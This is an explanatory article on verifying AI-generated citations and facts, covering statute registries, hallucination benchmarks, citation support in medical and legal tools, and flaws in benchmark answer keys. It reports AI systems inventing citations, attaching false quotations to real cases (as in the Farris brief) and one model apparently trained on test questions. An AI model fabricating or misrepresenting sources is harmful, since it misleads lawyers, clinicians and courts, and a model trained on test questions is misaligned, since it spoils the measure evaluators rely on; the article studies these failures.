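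A separate registry of statute texts offered a more direct check because it doesn't depend on which articles courts have cited. Ovcharov used it to check 54 distinct citations that were missing from the sparse snapshot, and all 54 articles were real. The citations came from a fifth system, LEX Chat, not one of the four models in the table. In one answer about customs violations, LEX Chat cited Articles 461 to 466 of the Customs Code, which make up the chapter on that subject, but the sparse snapshot contained none of them.

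The check's flags were always wrong, so they gave no information about which citations were invented. The experiment also did not measure how many invented citations the check missed. Ovcharov therefore now rejects his interpretation from the first version of the study, which took the 54 false alarms as a sign that the check was cautious, flagging too much but missing nothing.

Ovcharov left LEX Chat out of the main comparison because it retrieves documents from the same court register that supplied the graph. Such a system will tend to cite what the graph contains, so LEX Chat's score of 0.873 with the sparse snapshot, the highest of any system, doesn't prove that retrieval prevents invented citations. LEX Chat also cited nothing in 21 of its 100 answers, compared with six to nine for the others.

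### What the dense registry flagged

Across all five systems, the answers contained 1,108 distinct citations to articles of the codes. The dense snapshot lacked only four of them.

| Citation | What the statute registry showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Housing Code, Article 393 | The code ends at Article 193 | Invented |
| Civil Code, Article 1522 | The code ends at Article 1308 | Invented |
| Labour Code, Article 210 | The article is in force | Real, but no harvested decision cites it |
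| Labour Code, Article 261 | The code ends at Article 265, and 261 is missing from every edition | Unknown |

Article 261 may have been repealed. Articles 262 and 264 are missing too, while 263 and 265 are present, and a program that collects article texts would skip articles whose text had been removed. But the registry's historical records may be incomplete. Looking up the number can't show whether an article was repealed or invented, which matters to a user because citing a repealed article points to out-of-date knowledge rather than fabrication.

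The dense snapshot is clearly the better reference, but it can't rank the models. Each of the four had exactly one missing citation, and their scores differ because a missing citation lowers an answer's score more when the answer has few others. Nova Lite's missing citation was evidently the only one in its answer, so that answer scored zero. With the other 90 answers perfect, its average was 0.989. Nova Pro's missing citation was one of many in its answer, so it lowered the average less.

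When Ovcharov resampled the 100 questions to estimate uncertainty, no two models differed significantly at any registry size. The sparse ranking was no more reliable than the dense one.

When a registry is sparse, differences between models' scores mostly reflect gaps in the registry. Adding records fills those gaps, but then nearly every citation passes and the models' scores barely differ. Ovcharov accepts that more questions would help if the remaining differences are real. But if a model invents one citation in several hundred, an evaluator needs many thousands of citations to measure that rate with any precision.

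The dense check is still useful for catching the occasional invented article in a single document, which is what a court or law firm wants. But Ovcharov's program didn't extract citations to individual laws outside the codes, so a model could invent one without losing points. The study also covers a country whose law is mostly in numbered codes. In the United States, where lawyers mainly cite earlier decisions, he expects gaps in registries to be a bigger problem, though he hasn't tested this.

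Ovcharov also used the graph to train a small model to prefer a short text with a genuine citation over the same text with that citation altered. It learned to do so 99.7% of the time. However, in about a quarter of the pairs, the altered citation had an article number between 9000 and 9999, far beyond the end of any Ukrainian code, so the model could pick the right text by noticing the long number. In another half of the pairs, the article number was attached to the wrong code. The high score doesn't show that the model learned which articles exist, let alone which one governs a dispute.

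### Scoring existence and content separately

A registry of statutes can't be used to check a citation to a medical guideline or a physics paper. The benchmark *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) uses the open web instead. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim.

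For everything except programming, a judge model picks out individual claims with their citations, searches the web and, where it can, reads the full text of the source. It then checks whether the source exists and matches the citation, and whether it contains what the tested model attributed to it. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. If a website blocks access, the judge records a technical failure, an outcome the Ukrainian check lacked, and doesn't count it against the tested model.

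The table shows the share of claims that failed, for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search. Both models date from late 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

| Model | Legal cases, either failure | Medical guidelines, either failure | Research, either failure | Research, source failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 28.1% |
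| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 38.6% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 7.0% |

Fan and colleagues reported the two kinds of failure separately only for research questions. On those questions, web search cut the share of claims with a bad source from about a third to about 7%. Most of the remaining failures were claims that cited a real source that didn't contain what the model said it did. On legal questions, search helped Claude but not GPT-5.2.

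Incorrect references can also recur within a conversation. Among the seven models for which Fan and colleagues traced them, 4 to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared in later answers. A model can see its earlier answers and may treat the references in them as correct.

### When a real source fails the check

The judge must reject a citation if any detail in it, such as a page number, year or court, is wrong, even if the error is an obvious slip. One answer cited a real 1992 article in the *American Journal of Physics* as running from page 637 to 644. The judge rejected the citation because publisher records give the last page as 645, but a human annotator accepted it. In another case, the judge found a real US appeals court decision online but marked the reference as failed because it couldn't confirm the decision's volume and page in the law reports. The annotator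 confirmed both.

So the failure rates in the last column of the table overstate how often the models invented a source, because they include some real sources cited with small mistakes. Looser matching could accept invented sources like *Varghese*, whose citation pointed to a real page and had the right year. A better report would separate "no such source" from "the source exists but these details are wrong", since a reader can fix the second kind in a minute.

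The judge is fairly reliable under its own rules. On roughly 120 claims about research, it agreed with the consensus of two human annotators 97.0% of the time about whether the source existed and 87.9% of the time about its content. The annotators agreed with each other on 93.5% of the references. Some of their disagreements were oversights, but most involved citations with only an author and a year, which may fit several works or none, so whether the source exists isn't a yes-or-no question.

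### Invented references in research papers

Invented references also get into published research. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported finding at least 100 of them in about 50 papers, after scanning more than 4,800 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. That is about one paper in a hundred. If a typical paper has 40 references, about one reference in 2,000 was invented. This is far below the failure rates in HalluHard, probably because most researchers still take most of their references from papers they have found themselves. Like the court database, GPTZero's figure covers only what somebody detected, and the company has a commercial interest in the problem. But we know how many papers it scanned, so we can calculate a rate. These papers had all passed peer review, so reviewers can't have been looking up every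 reference.

In another experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about obscure but real papers, such as who wrote them or which journal published them, and the same questions about papers that don't exist. The models declined to answer more often when the paper was fictitious. They made up answers more often about real papers with few citations, perhaps because their training data contained just enough about those papers to prompt a guess.

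Registries are most likely to lack obscure works. Databases of scholarly papers cover recent journal articles well, but are patchier for old books, theses and reports. If a cited thesis isn't in the database, the model may have invented it, or it may be held by a university library that never put its catalogue online. The checker should report such a reference as "not found" rather than "invented" until someone has looked elsewhere.

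### How fake citations get into the registry

So far the errors have mostly come from registries that are missing real sources, but a registry can also include sources that don't exist. The Ukrainian graph counts an article as real if any decision cites it. If a lawyer cites Article 1522 of the Civil Code and the judge writes that no such article exists, the judge's decision contains the citation. A program that extracts citations from decisions will add Article 1522 to the graph, and the next model to cite it will pass the check.

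Invented cases can appear by name in real American court decisions, so finding a case's name in one doesn't prove that the case exists. The decision in *Mata v. Avianca* names invented cases to explain why they are false. Other courts have mistakenly relied on such cases. In 2025, in *Shahid v. Esaam*, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a lower court's order that had relied on two cases that didn't exist. Before the appeal, anyone searching for those two cases would have found a judge citing them.

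In research, the same thing can happen through reference lists. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only as citations in other papers. This is helpful for an old book that nobody has scanned, but an invented reference can get an entry the same way. If other authors copy the reference without looking for the paper, its citation count rises and it begins to look well established.

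False entries accumulate easily in Ovcharov's dense graph, which has 356 entries for articles of the Ukrainian constitution, although the constitution has only 161. He attributes the errors to the software that extracted the citations and doesn't mention chatbots, but false entries from either source would affect a checker in the same way. Some invented citations will match a false entry and pass, so the true number of invented citations may be higher than the dense snapshot suggests. Enlarging such a registry makes the problem worse, because one bad record among 331 million is enough to create a false entry.

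Dropping entries with only one or two citations would remove many of the false ones, but also real articles that courts rarely cite. A safer registry records the official act or publication itself, such as the legislature's text of a statute, the issuing court's copy of a decision, or the journal's record of an article, and lists mentions by others separately. It would list several mentions of *Varghese* but have no court's copy of the decision.

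Dated copies of records also help. A case supposedly decided in 2019 should appear in a good 2021 copy of the court's records, and ChatGPT, released in November 2022, can't have contaminated that copy. But someone has to keep the old copies. Ovcharov can no longer query his sparse snapshot because a routine update overwrote it within ten weeks.

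## Checking that a source supports the claim

A registry can show that a source exists, but somebody has to read the source to check whether it supports the claim. Reading has become the larger part of the work because AI systems that search for documents before answering seldom need to invent one. HalluHard showed that they more often cite a real source for something it doesn't contain.

### How a system finds and cites a source

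Most AI systems that cite sources use retrieval grounding, which means fetching documents and having a model base its answer on them. Suppose a doctor asks what blood pressure a man with hypertension and kidney disease should aim for. The American guideline recommends a reading below 130/80. A system has to complete five steps to give that answer with a correct citation.

| Step | What the system does | What can go wrong |
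|---|---|---|
| Query | Turns the question into a search | The search leaves out the kidney disease |
| Search | Ranks documents by how well they match | An outdated guideline comes first, or the right one is missing |
| Selection | Keeps a few passages for the model to read | The excerpt stops before an exception |
| Generation | Writes an answer from the passages | The model misreads a passage or adds a detail from memory |
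| Citation | Attaches a source to each claim | The source covers a different claim, or only half of this one |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how often a search of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes returned the exact section on which they had based a question. A keyword search that returned five sections found it for 72.5% of the questions. The best language model, choosing from short summaries of the sections, found it for 93.2% and returned about four sections. These figures slightly understate how well the searches worked, since another section may contain the same advice. But when a search returns no section with the advice, the model answering the question has to decline, or answer from memory and cite whatever it received.

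Searching is harder in law. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, point out that a passage may closely match the wording of a question and still come from the wrong state or decade. A tool can also search and answer without catching a false premise in the question. When they asked Lexis+ AI, a commercial research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real Virginia case in which another judge had written the opinion.

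### Support, precision and recall

A source supports a claim if, read fairly, it states or implies that claim. Zhang and colleagues distinguish four verdicts. The table shows how they apply to a passage that recommends a blood pressure below 130/80 for adults with hypertension and kidney disease.

| Claim about the patient | Verdict |
|---|---|
| He should aim for a reading below 130/80 | Full support |
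| He should aim for a reading below 130/80 and measure it at home twice a day | Partial support |
| He should eat less salt | No support |
| A reading of 145/90 is low enough for him | Contradiction |

A claim may be true even if its source doesn't support it. Eating less salt may well be good advice for this patient, but the passage gives no reason to think so.

Evaluators summarise the verdicts for a whole answer with two measures. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim, and citation recall is the share of claims that a citation supports.

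| Citation | Claims |
|---|---|
| One citation, which fully supports the claim | 5 |
| One citation, which partially supports it | 2 |
| One citation, which doesn't support it | 1 |
| None | 2 |

Five of the eight citations fully support their claim, so precision is 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5%. Recall is 5 ÷ 10, or 50%. If the evaluator accepts partial support, precision rises to 87.5% and recall to 70%. Readers therefore need to know the rule for partial support to interpret a published figure.

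Precision or recall alone can mislead. A developer could raise precision to 100% by deleting the three weak citations, but half the claims would still lack support. Attaching five sources to every claim might raise recall, but readers would have many more pages to read.

### Support, reliance and truth

Neither measure shows whether the model relied on the source or whether the source is correct. People often confuse these questions with whether the source supports the claim.

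A claim can be true even when the cited source doesn't support it. Magesh and colleagues give the example of a response that correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. A source can also fully support a claim that is wrong, as when a model accurately reports an outdated guideline.

It is harder to observe whether a model relied on the source it cites, because it may write an answer from memory and then attach a source that happens to agree. If the guideline lowered its target from 130/80 to 120/80, a model answering from memory might keep recommending 130/80 while citing the new edition. An evaluator can test for this by changing the number in the retrieved passage and seeing whether the answer changes too.

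Reading a source can settle whether it supports a claim, and an experiment on the AI system can provide evidence of whether the system relied on that source to make the claim. Whether the source is right depends on the trials, measurements or official acts behind it.

### Medical claims with word-for-word quotations

When a citation points to a long guideline, the reader still has to find the relevant sentence, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could quote that sentence. They had a language model write 222 questions from the four guidelines. For each question, fourteen models received the same retrieved sections and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim.

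A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then decided whether the quotations supported the claim. It was given only the question, the claim and the quotations, not the rest of the guideline. On a sample of 70 cases, its agreement with two human annotators (kappa 0.858 and 0.810) was about the same as their agreement with each other (0.853).

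| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Fully supported, among those | Fully supported, among all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 76.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.8% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.8% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 44.1% | 24.9% |

The third column is similar to citation precision, although it counts claims rather than citations, and the last column is similar to recall. The strict support rate in the third column ranged from 33.8% to 79.0% across all fourteen models. Only two of the 7,049 claims were contradicted outright, and most of the claims that fell short of strict support had partial support.

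In one typical case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting in the 12th week of pregnancy, to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation covered the dose and the purpose but not the 12th week, so a clinician who wanted to know when to start would still have to open the guideline. The real quotation may even make things worse, because readers are more likely to trust the detail it doesn't cover. Less often, a model turned "should" into "must" or extended advice for one group of patients to everyone.

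Sentence length explains only part of the gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 5 wrote many long sentences, which contain more details to support, but among claims of under 25 words, sources still fully supported only 59.3% of its claims, compared with 81.0% of GPT-5.4's.

Most of the missing evidence was in the sections the models had received. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched those sections for it, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. This suggests that Claude Opus 5's main weakness was choosing quotations rather than reading the guideline. It doesn't prove that the model relied on the guideline, because the 12th week could have come from its training. Most models did better when told explicitly that their quotations must cover every point, but a gap remained.

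These conditions were favourable because every question had an answer in the guidelines. Zhang and colleagues also stress that they measured how easily a reader could verify the claims, not whether the claims were clinically correct.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews, the Gemini-written summaries shown above search results, are a harder test because they draw on the open web. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google in September 2026, and an overview appeared for 96.4% of them. The researchers split the overviews into 24,060 statements and used HallOumi, a model trained to compare statements with documents, to check each cited statement against its source.

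| Type of statement | Number |
|---|---|
| Cited, and a cited page supports it | 5,735 |
| Cited, and no cited page supports it | 6,440 |
| Factual, but without a citation | 4,996 |
| Cited, but at least one page was unreadable and the others didn't support it | 2,618 |
| Heading or conversational text | 4,271 |

HallOumi classified 47.1% of the 12,175 statements in the first two rows as supported by the cited pages. It was stricter than human coders. In a sample of 100 statements, it disagreed with them on 19, and in 16 of those the coders found support that it had missed. Correcting for this raises the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3 to 68.6%). If the total also includes factual statements without citations, the supported share is about 40%, which is roughly a measure of recall. One of the unsupported statements was an overview's instruction to a parent to keep a child awake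 after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages contained.

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score the overviews against HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, and found that better-supported overviews were not more accurate. The correlation between an overview's share of supported statements and its score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them (40.4% and 39.2%). On shorter questions, which are more like ordinary searches, the correlation was only 0.06.

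The researchers suggest several explanations. The cited pages may be out of date, Gemini may rely mostly on what it learned in training, or it may write the answer first and look for citations afterwards. They couldn't tell which is right, because that would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval.

The rubrics probably explain part of the result. Of the accuracy points that the overviews lost, 89% were for omissions and 11% for incorrect statements. Checking whether sources support an overview's statements can't detect what it omits. An overview that makes one well-supported statement about chest pain without mentioning an ambulance would have perfect citation precision but deserve a poor score from a physician. Errors by HallOumi and GPT-4.1 would also hide a weak relationship, though probably not a strong one.

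For 2,065 questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or dangerous claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained such a claim. A reader therefore can't assume that a medical summary with citations is accurate.

### Commercial legal research tools

Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they cite, and they can pay for tools that search curated databases instead of the open web. In early 2024, LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval had cut hallucinations "to nearly zero" in its Westlaw tool.

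Magesh and colleagues tested the claims between March and May 2024, using 202 questions registered in advance. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its responses both correct and properly supported, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research had the highest hallucination rate. Thomson Reuters' other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated on just over one question in six, but it refused or gave no sources for 62%, so more than four in ten of its sourced answers were hallucinations.

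Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land and cited a state supreme court decision without mentioning that the decision had struck the law down. LexisNexis could defend its slogan only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

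These figures are out of date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that both companies have since released new products, Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel and LexisNexis' Protégé, which the study didn't cover. Both companies disputed the findings. Thomson Reuters reported a lower rate in its internal tests, but the article cites a complaint that the companies have not shared such data.

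An independent comparison with lawyers followed in October 2025. According to the legal technology site LawNext, the evaluation company Vals AI put 210 research questions to three specialised tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers who worked without AI. Law firms and academics graded the answers without knowing who had produced them. The lawyers were 71% accurate, and the AI products were 79 to 81% accurate. On a separate score for citing reliable and relevant authorities, the specialised tools averaged 76% and ChatGPT 70%. Vals AI (2025) attributed this difference to the tools' legal databases, and found ChatGPT ahead only on questions that needed the latest information.

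The result is impressive, but it can't update the 2024 figures because Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis chose not to take part, and a third large vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication. Citing a relevant authority is also an easier standard to meet than citing one that supports the claim. LawNext's *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025) reports that law librarians had compared all three vendors' tools that February and found them competent on basic questions but occasionally inconsistent. The librarians tried only three research scenarios, far too few to estimate an error rate.

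### *United States v. Farris*

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with a brief that cited only real authorities but misrepresented them. The brief was for a drug defendant appealing an increase in his sentence. His court-appointed lawyer had a staff member produce a first draft with CoCounsel, an AI legal assistant, then worked on it for six hours. The judges became suspicious when they saw the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

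| What the brief contained | What the judges found |
|---|---|
| Three quotations, one from the sentencing guidelines and two from earlier decisions | None appears in the cited source |
| *Washington* reversed an increase on similar facts | *Washington* upheld the increase |
| *Anthony* rejected an increase because the defendant had supervised nobody | The defendant had admitted supervising, and the court objected to how the trial court had counted participants |

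All of these citations would have passed a registry check. The judges found the errors by reading the sources, and the lawyer conceded that the false quotations came from the AI and that he hadn't checked the draft properly. The judges refused to pay him for the appeal, referred him for possible discipline and removed him from the case, so Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

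This brief shows that a newer product from an established vendor can still make the kind of mistake that Magesh and colleagues found in 2024, though a single brief isn't enough to tell how often CoCounsel does so. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions another federal case, from October 2026, in which the person who wrote the filings admitted relying on legal propositions from one of Westlaw's AI tools without checking them. The paper also describes a proposed Texas rule under which anyone who signs a filing would vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

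### Newer tests, and models as checkers

Later tests of legal AI have mostly measured other things. In August 2026, Tyler Alexander of Thomson Reuters described an evaluation in which experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks (*When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, 2026). Thomson Reuters chose the tasks and ran the test, so the evaluation isn't independent. A November evaluation by Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures is independent of the large legal vendors, but it covers 23 AI models rather than commercial research tools. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that the models met only 30 to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey, reports that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and rarely measure the same task, while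 the products keep changing.

One newer study, *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), addresses support directly by testing whether models could catch errors like those in *Farris*. Verma took about 2,750 genuine citations from court opinions and briefs and altered some of them. The easy version replaced the original citation with one to an unrelated case. The hard version changed only the page number, so that the citation pointed to another part of the same decision. Fourteen model configurations then read the cited text and judged whether it supported the lawyer's or judge's statement.

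The models caught 93 to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37 to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52 to 83% in briefs. They evidently accepted a page because it was on the same topic, even though it didn't support the statement. They missed many wrong pages despite having the text of the cited page, whereas the agents that Liu and colleagues tested often lacked page numbers.

The models that caught the most errors also raised more false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 60.6% of the citations to wrong pages but also flagged 34.9% of the correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of the wrong ones and flagged 4.1% of the correct ones. Telling the models to check whether the cited page itself supported the claim increased both the errors caught and the false alarms.

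Some of the apparent misses may not be mistakes, because a nearby page can support the same statement. Legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84 to 88% of the time. Disagreement over labels may explain some of the misses, but it hardly explains why models accepted half the wrong pages. A firm could reasonably use such a checker to find citations to the wrong case, but a person would still have to read the page.

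### Does grounding only move trust to the source?

The main objection to retrieval grounding is that it requires trusting a document instead of the model. Guidelines can be out of date, and many published findings fail to replicate. A system that reports such sources faithfully will repeat their errors. Web search makes this worse, because the system also chooses the sources. Agnoli and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited fewer than half of Google's own top five results, and drew more on commercial health sites and less on academic and government ones.

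The objection is correct about truth, since support can't make a claim more reliable than its source. But trusting a document instead of the model can still be an improvement. The guideline existed before the doctor asked her question, it was written independently of the AI company, and other doctors can criticise it. If it contains a mistake, one correction helps everybody who uses it. An answer that a model composes from memory has none of these advantages.

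Defenders of grounding also reply that it makes claims faster to check. The lawyers in the Vals AI comparison took about 23 minutes to answer a question, but comparing a sentence with a quotation beside it might take half a minute. Zhang and colleagues asked for quotations instead of links to save this time.

If a quotation covers only half the claim, as with the aspirin advice, the reader still has to open the source. A complete quotation can also mislead. Someone who compared Lexis+ AI's description of the Missouri law with the court's own summary of it would find that they matched, but would have to read further to learn that the law was void. A quotation makes it easy to check that the source supports the claim, but checking whether the source still applies, or whether a later paragraph reverses the point, takes as much work as before.

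Readers also have to check the sources they are given. Agnoli and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely compare an AI Overview with its sources, and that they trust an answer more when it has citations. Citations can therefore raise confidence in a claim that nobody has checked. Farris's lawyer, who had 40 years of experience and a professional duty to check, could have exposed the false quotations by opening three documents. A program that rejects any quotation missing from the cited source would help readers like him more than another link would. Zhang and colleagues' program already rejects such quotations without using a judge model.

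## Answer keys in fact-checking benchmarks

A program could compute the answer key for the solar cell questions from a table of reported values. But most benchmarks that test a model's factual accuracy, or an automatic checker's ability to judge factual claims, mix history, politics, science and biography, so their keys come from a reference text, a web search or people's judgment.

### From Wikipedia to one agreed answer

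For FEVER, a benchmark from 2018, annotators wrote claims by rewording or altering sentences from Wikipedia. Other annotators marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and recorded the Wikipedia sentences that settled it. The answer key therefore reflects what Wikipedia contained at the time, and a true claim that Wikipedia didn't cover would be marked as lacking enough information.

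FActScore, from 2023, extended the idea to long answers. A program splits an answer into atomic facts, short statements that each make one point, and calculates the share that a reference text supports. For example, if a model writes that a chemist was born in Oslo in 1950, studied in Bergen, won a national prize in 1988 and played the cello, each of those facts is checked separately.

| Atomic fact | Her Wikipedia article | Supported |
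|---|---|---|
| She was born in Oslo | Oslo | Yes |
| She was born in 1950 | 1950 | Yes |
| She studied in Bergen | Bergen | Yes |
| She won a national prize | Names the prize | Yes |
| She won it in 1988 | 1989 | No |
| She played the cello | Nothing | No |

The answer scores 4 out of 6, or 67%. If she did play the cello, the score should be 5 out of 6, or 83%. Such errors matter most for people with short articles, who are also the people a model is most likely to make things up about.

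SAFE (2024) checks answers against Google Search results instead of a fixed text. A model splits each answer into atomic facts, writes search queries for each fact, and decides whether the returned snippets support it. This greatly improves coverage, but the answer key can change from day to day with the search results.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 questions that each have one short answer, such as which US television station first showed a certain Canadian series. One trainer wrote each question and its answer, and a second answered it without seeing the first answer. The researchers kept a question only if the two answers matched and the trainers' sources came from at least two websites. To keep the questions hard, they also required at least one of four answers from OpenAI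 models to be wrong. The best model in the original tests, o1-preview, got 42.7% right.

### Wrong answers in the key

Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions to estimate how often two agreeing trainers were wrong. An automatic grader marked 56 of these answers as incorrect. The researchers found that 15 were the grader's mistakes, 13 were the trainer's, and 28 were due to faults in the questions or the key, so they put the error rate at around 3%. In one of those 28 cases, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. In another, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce had appeared at the same exhibition in two different years.

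In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google made further corrections to SimpleQA. They cut it to 1,000 questions, partly by removing most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They also compared sources for the remaining questions and recorded how each step changed the score of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
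|---|---|---|
| Before comparing sources | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| After removing or correcting non-numerical questions with conflicting sources | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| After removing numerical questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| After accepting a range of values for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| After removing questions that all the leading models got right | 1,000 | 55.6% |

Fixing the answer key raised Gemini's score by 4.4 percentage points, and removing easy questions then lowered it by 2.8 points, although the model was the same throughout. The score is useful for comparing models on the same version of the test, but it isn't an estimate of how often Gemini is right about facts in general.

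Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, after comparing sources, far more than the original estimate of 3%. They may have been stricter, but the selection of hard questions probably contributed. If the key is wrong, a correct answer gets marked wrong, so the question looks hard. Suppose 30 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and a model answers 40% of the other 970 questions correctly. It will be marked wrong on 582 of those and on all 30 with wrong keys. A developer who keeps only these 612 questions raises the share of wrong keys from 3% to almost 5%.

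A small error rate in an answer key matters more as models improve. A model that answers 95% of the 970 sound questions correctly makes about 49 real mistakes, but it is also marked wrong on the 30 faulty questions, so nearly 40% of its apparent mistakes are errors in the key. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) argues that its field has reached this stage, with leading models answering more than 90% of items correctly.

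*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces wrong keys to three recurring causes. Some come from the rule used to build the benchmark, for example when a program inserts a flaw into an answer that is still the better one. Developers copied others from older benchmarks along with the questions. The rest belong to questions without a single best answer, like the one about Lennon's car.

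### What the latest scores count

In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) published FACTS, a group of tests including one for answering from memory and one for answering with web search. These three results are from *The FACTS Leaderboard*. All three models now have stronger successors.

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
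| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

Claude's low score from memory may partly reflect caution, since some models decline to answer when they are unsure. Epoch AI, a research group that runs SimpleQA Verified independently, found that this distorted its comparisons. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for mistakes, and the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Its scores now measure what a model can recall when pushed to answer, not how far a user can trust the answers it gives when free to decline. Epoch AI also suspects that one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, was trained on the questions.

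Other benchmarks penalise guessing. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, from the company Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that this is the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) explains that, of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the rate is the share it answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. If the new version uses the same definition, Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all the questions (4.2% of 55%). In June, the rate was 86% for GPT-5.5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.8.

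Scores on hard questions understate how well models answer everyday ones, but models don't get perfect scores on easy questions either. Google DeepMind's new Humanity's First Exam repeats easy questions many times and measures how many a model gets right every time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports a top score of 92.4%.

### Keys for long research reports

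Short questions can have one agreed answer, but a growing share of AI output consists of research reports with hundreds of claims. Benchmark developers have tried several kinds of answer key for these reports. For *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 drafted checklists and experts corrected them. Many items require only that a report include something, such as the size of a market in 2024, so a report that gives the wrong size can still pass them. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines a rubric of 101 expert-written items with a check of each claim against the report's own cited sources. This check can show that the sources support a claim, but not that the claim is true.

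*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the web as the answer key, much as SAFE did. An agent built on GPT-5 mini extracted statements from 900 reports by nine AI systems, searched for evidence and marked each statement right, wrong or unknown. The share marked right ranged from 59% for Perplexity to 82% for Manus. Unknown statements outnumbered wrong ones for every system, so a low share often means the agent couldn't find evidence.

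Four experts also marked 80 of the statements and agreed with the agent on 73%. A further expert rechecked 20 of the disputed statements and sided with the agent on 70% of them. However, that expert had help from GPT-5.2, which is closely related to the model behind the agent, and may have made some of the same mistakes. The recheck shows that the experts' marks were not a reliable answer key, but it can't be used to measure the agent's accuracy.

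### Planted errors as known answers

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of using experts' judgments as the answer key for AI-written reports. The experts were doctoral students in fields such as control theory, public health and environmental engineering, who asked questions on topics they had published on as first author. AI systems wrote reports answering their questions, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The students then judged about 40 claims per report, mostly ones that mattered to the report's argument or that a model had flagged as doubtful.

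To find out how often the specialists were right, the researchers planted errors in real sentences from the reports, which gave them claims with known answers. Settling open questions in control theory themselves would have taken as long as it took the specialists.

| Original | Altered version |
|---|---|
| Guo's paper is about mobile resistance genes and Forsberg's is about persistent ones | The two papers are swapped |
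| About one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells | One in every 300 cells |
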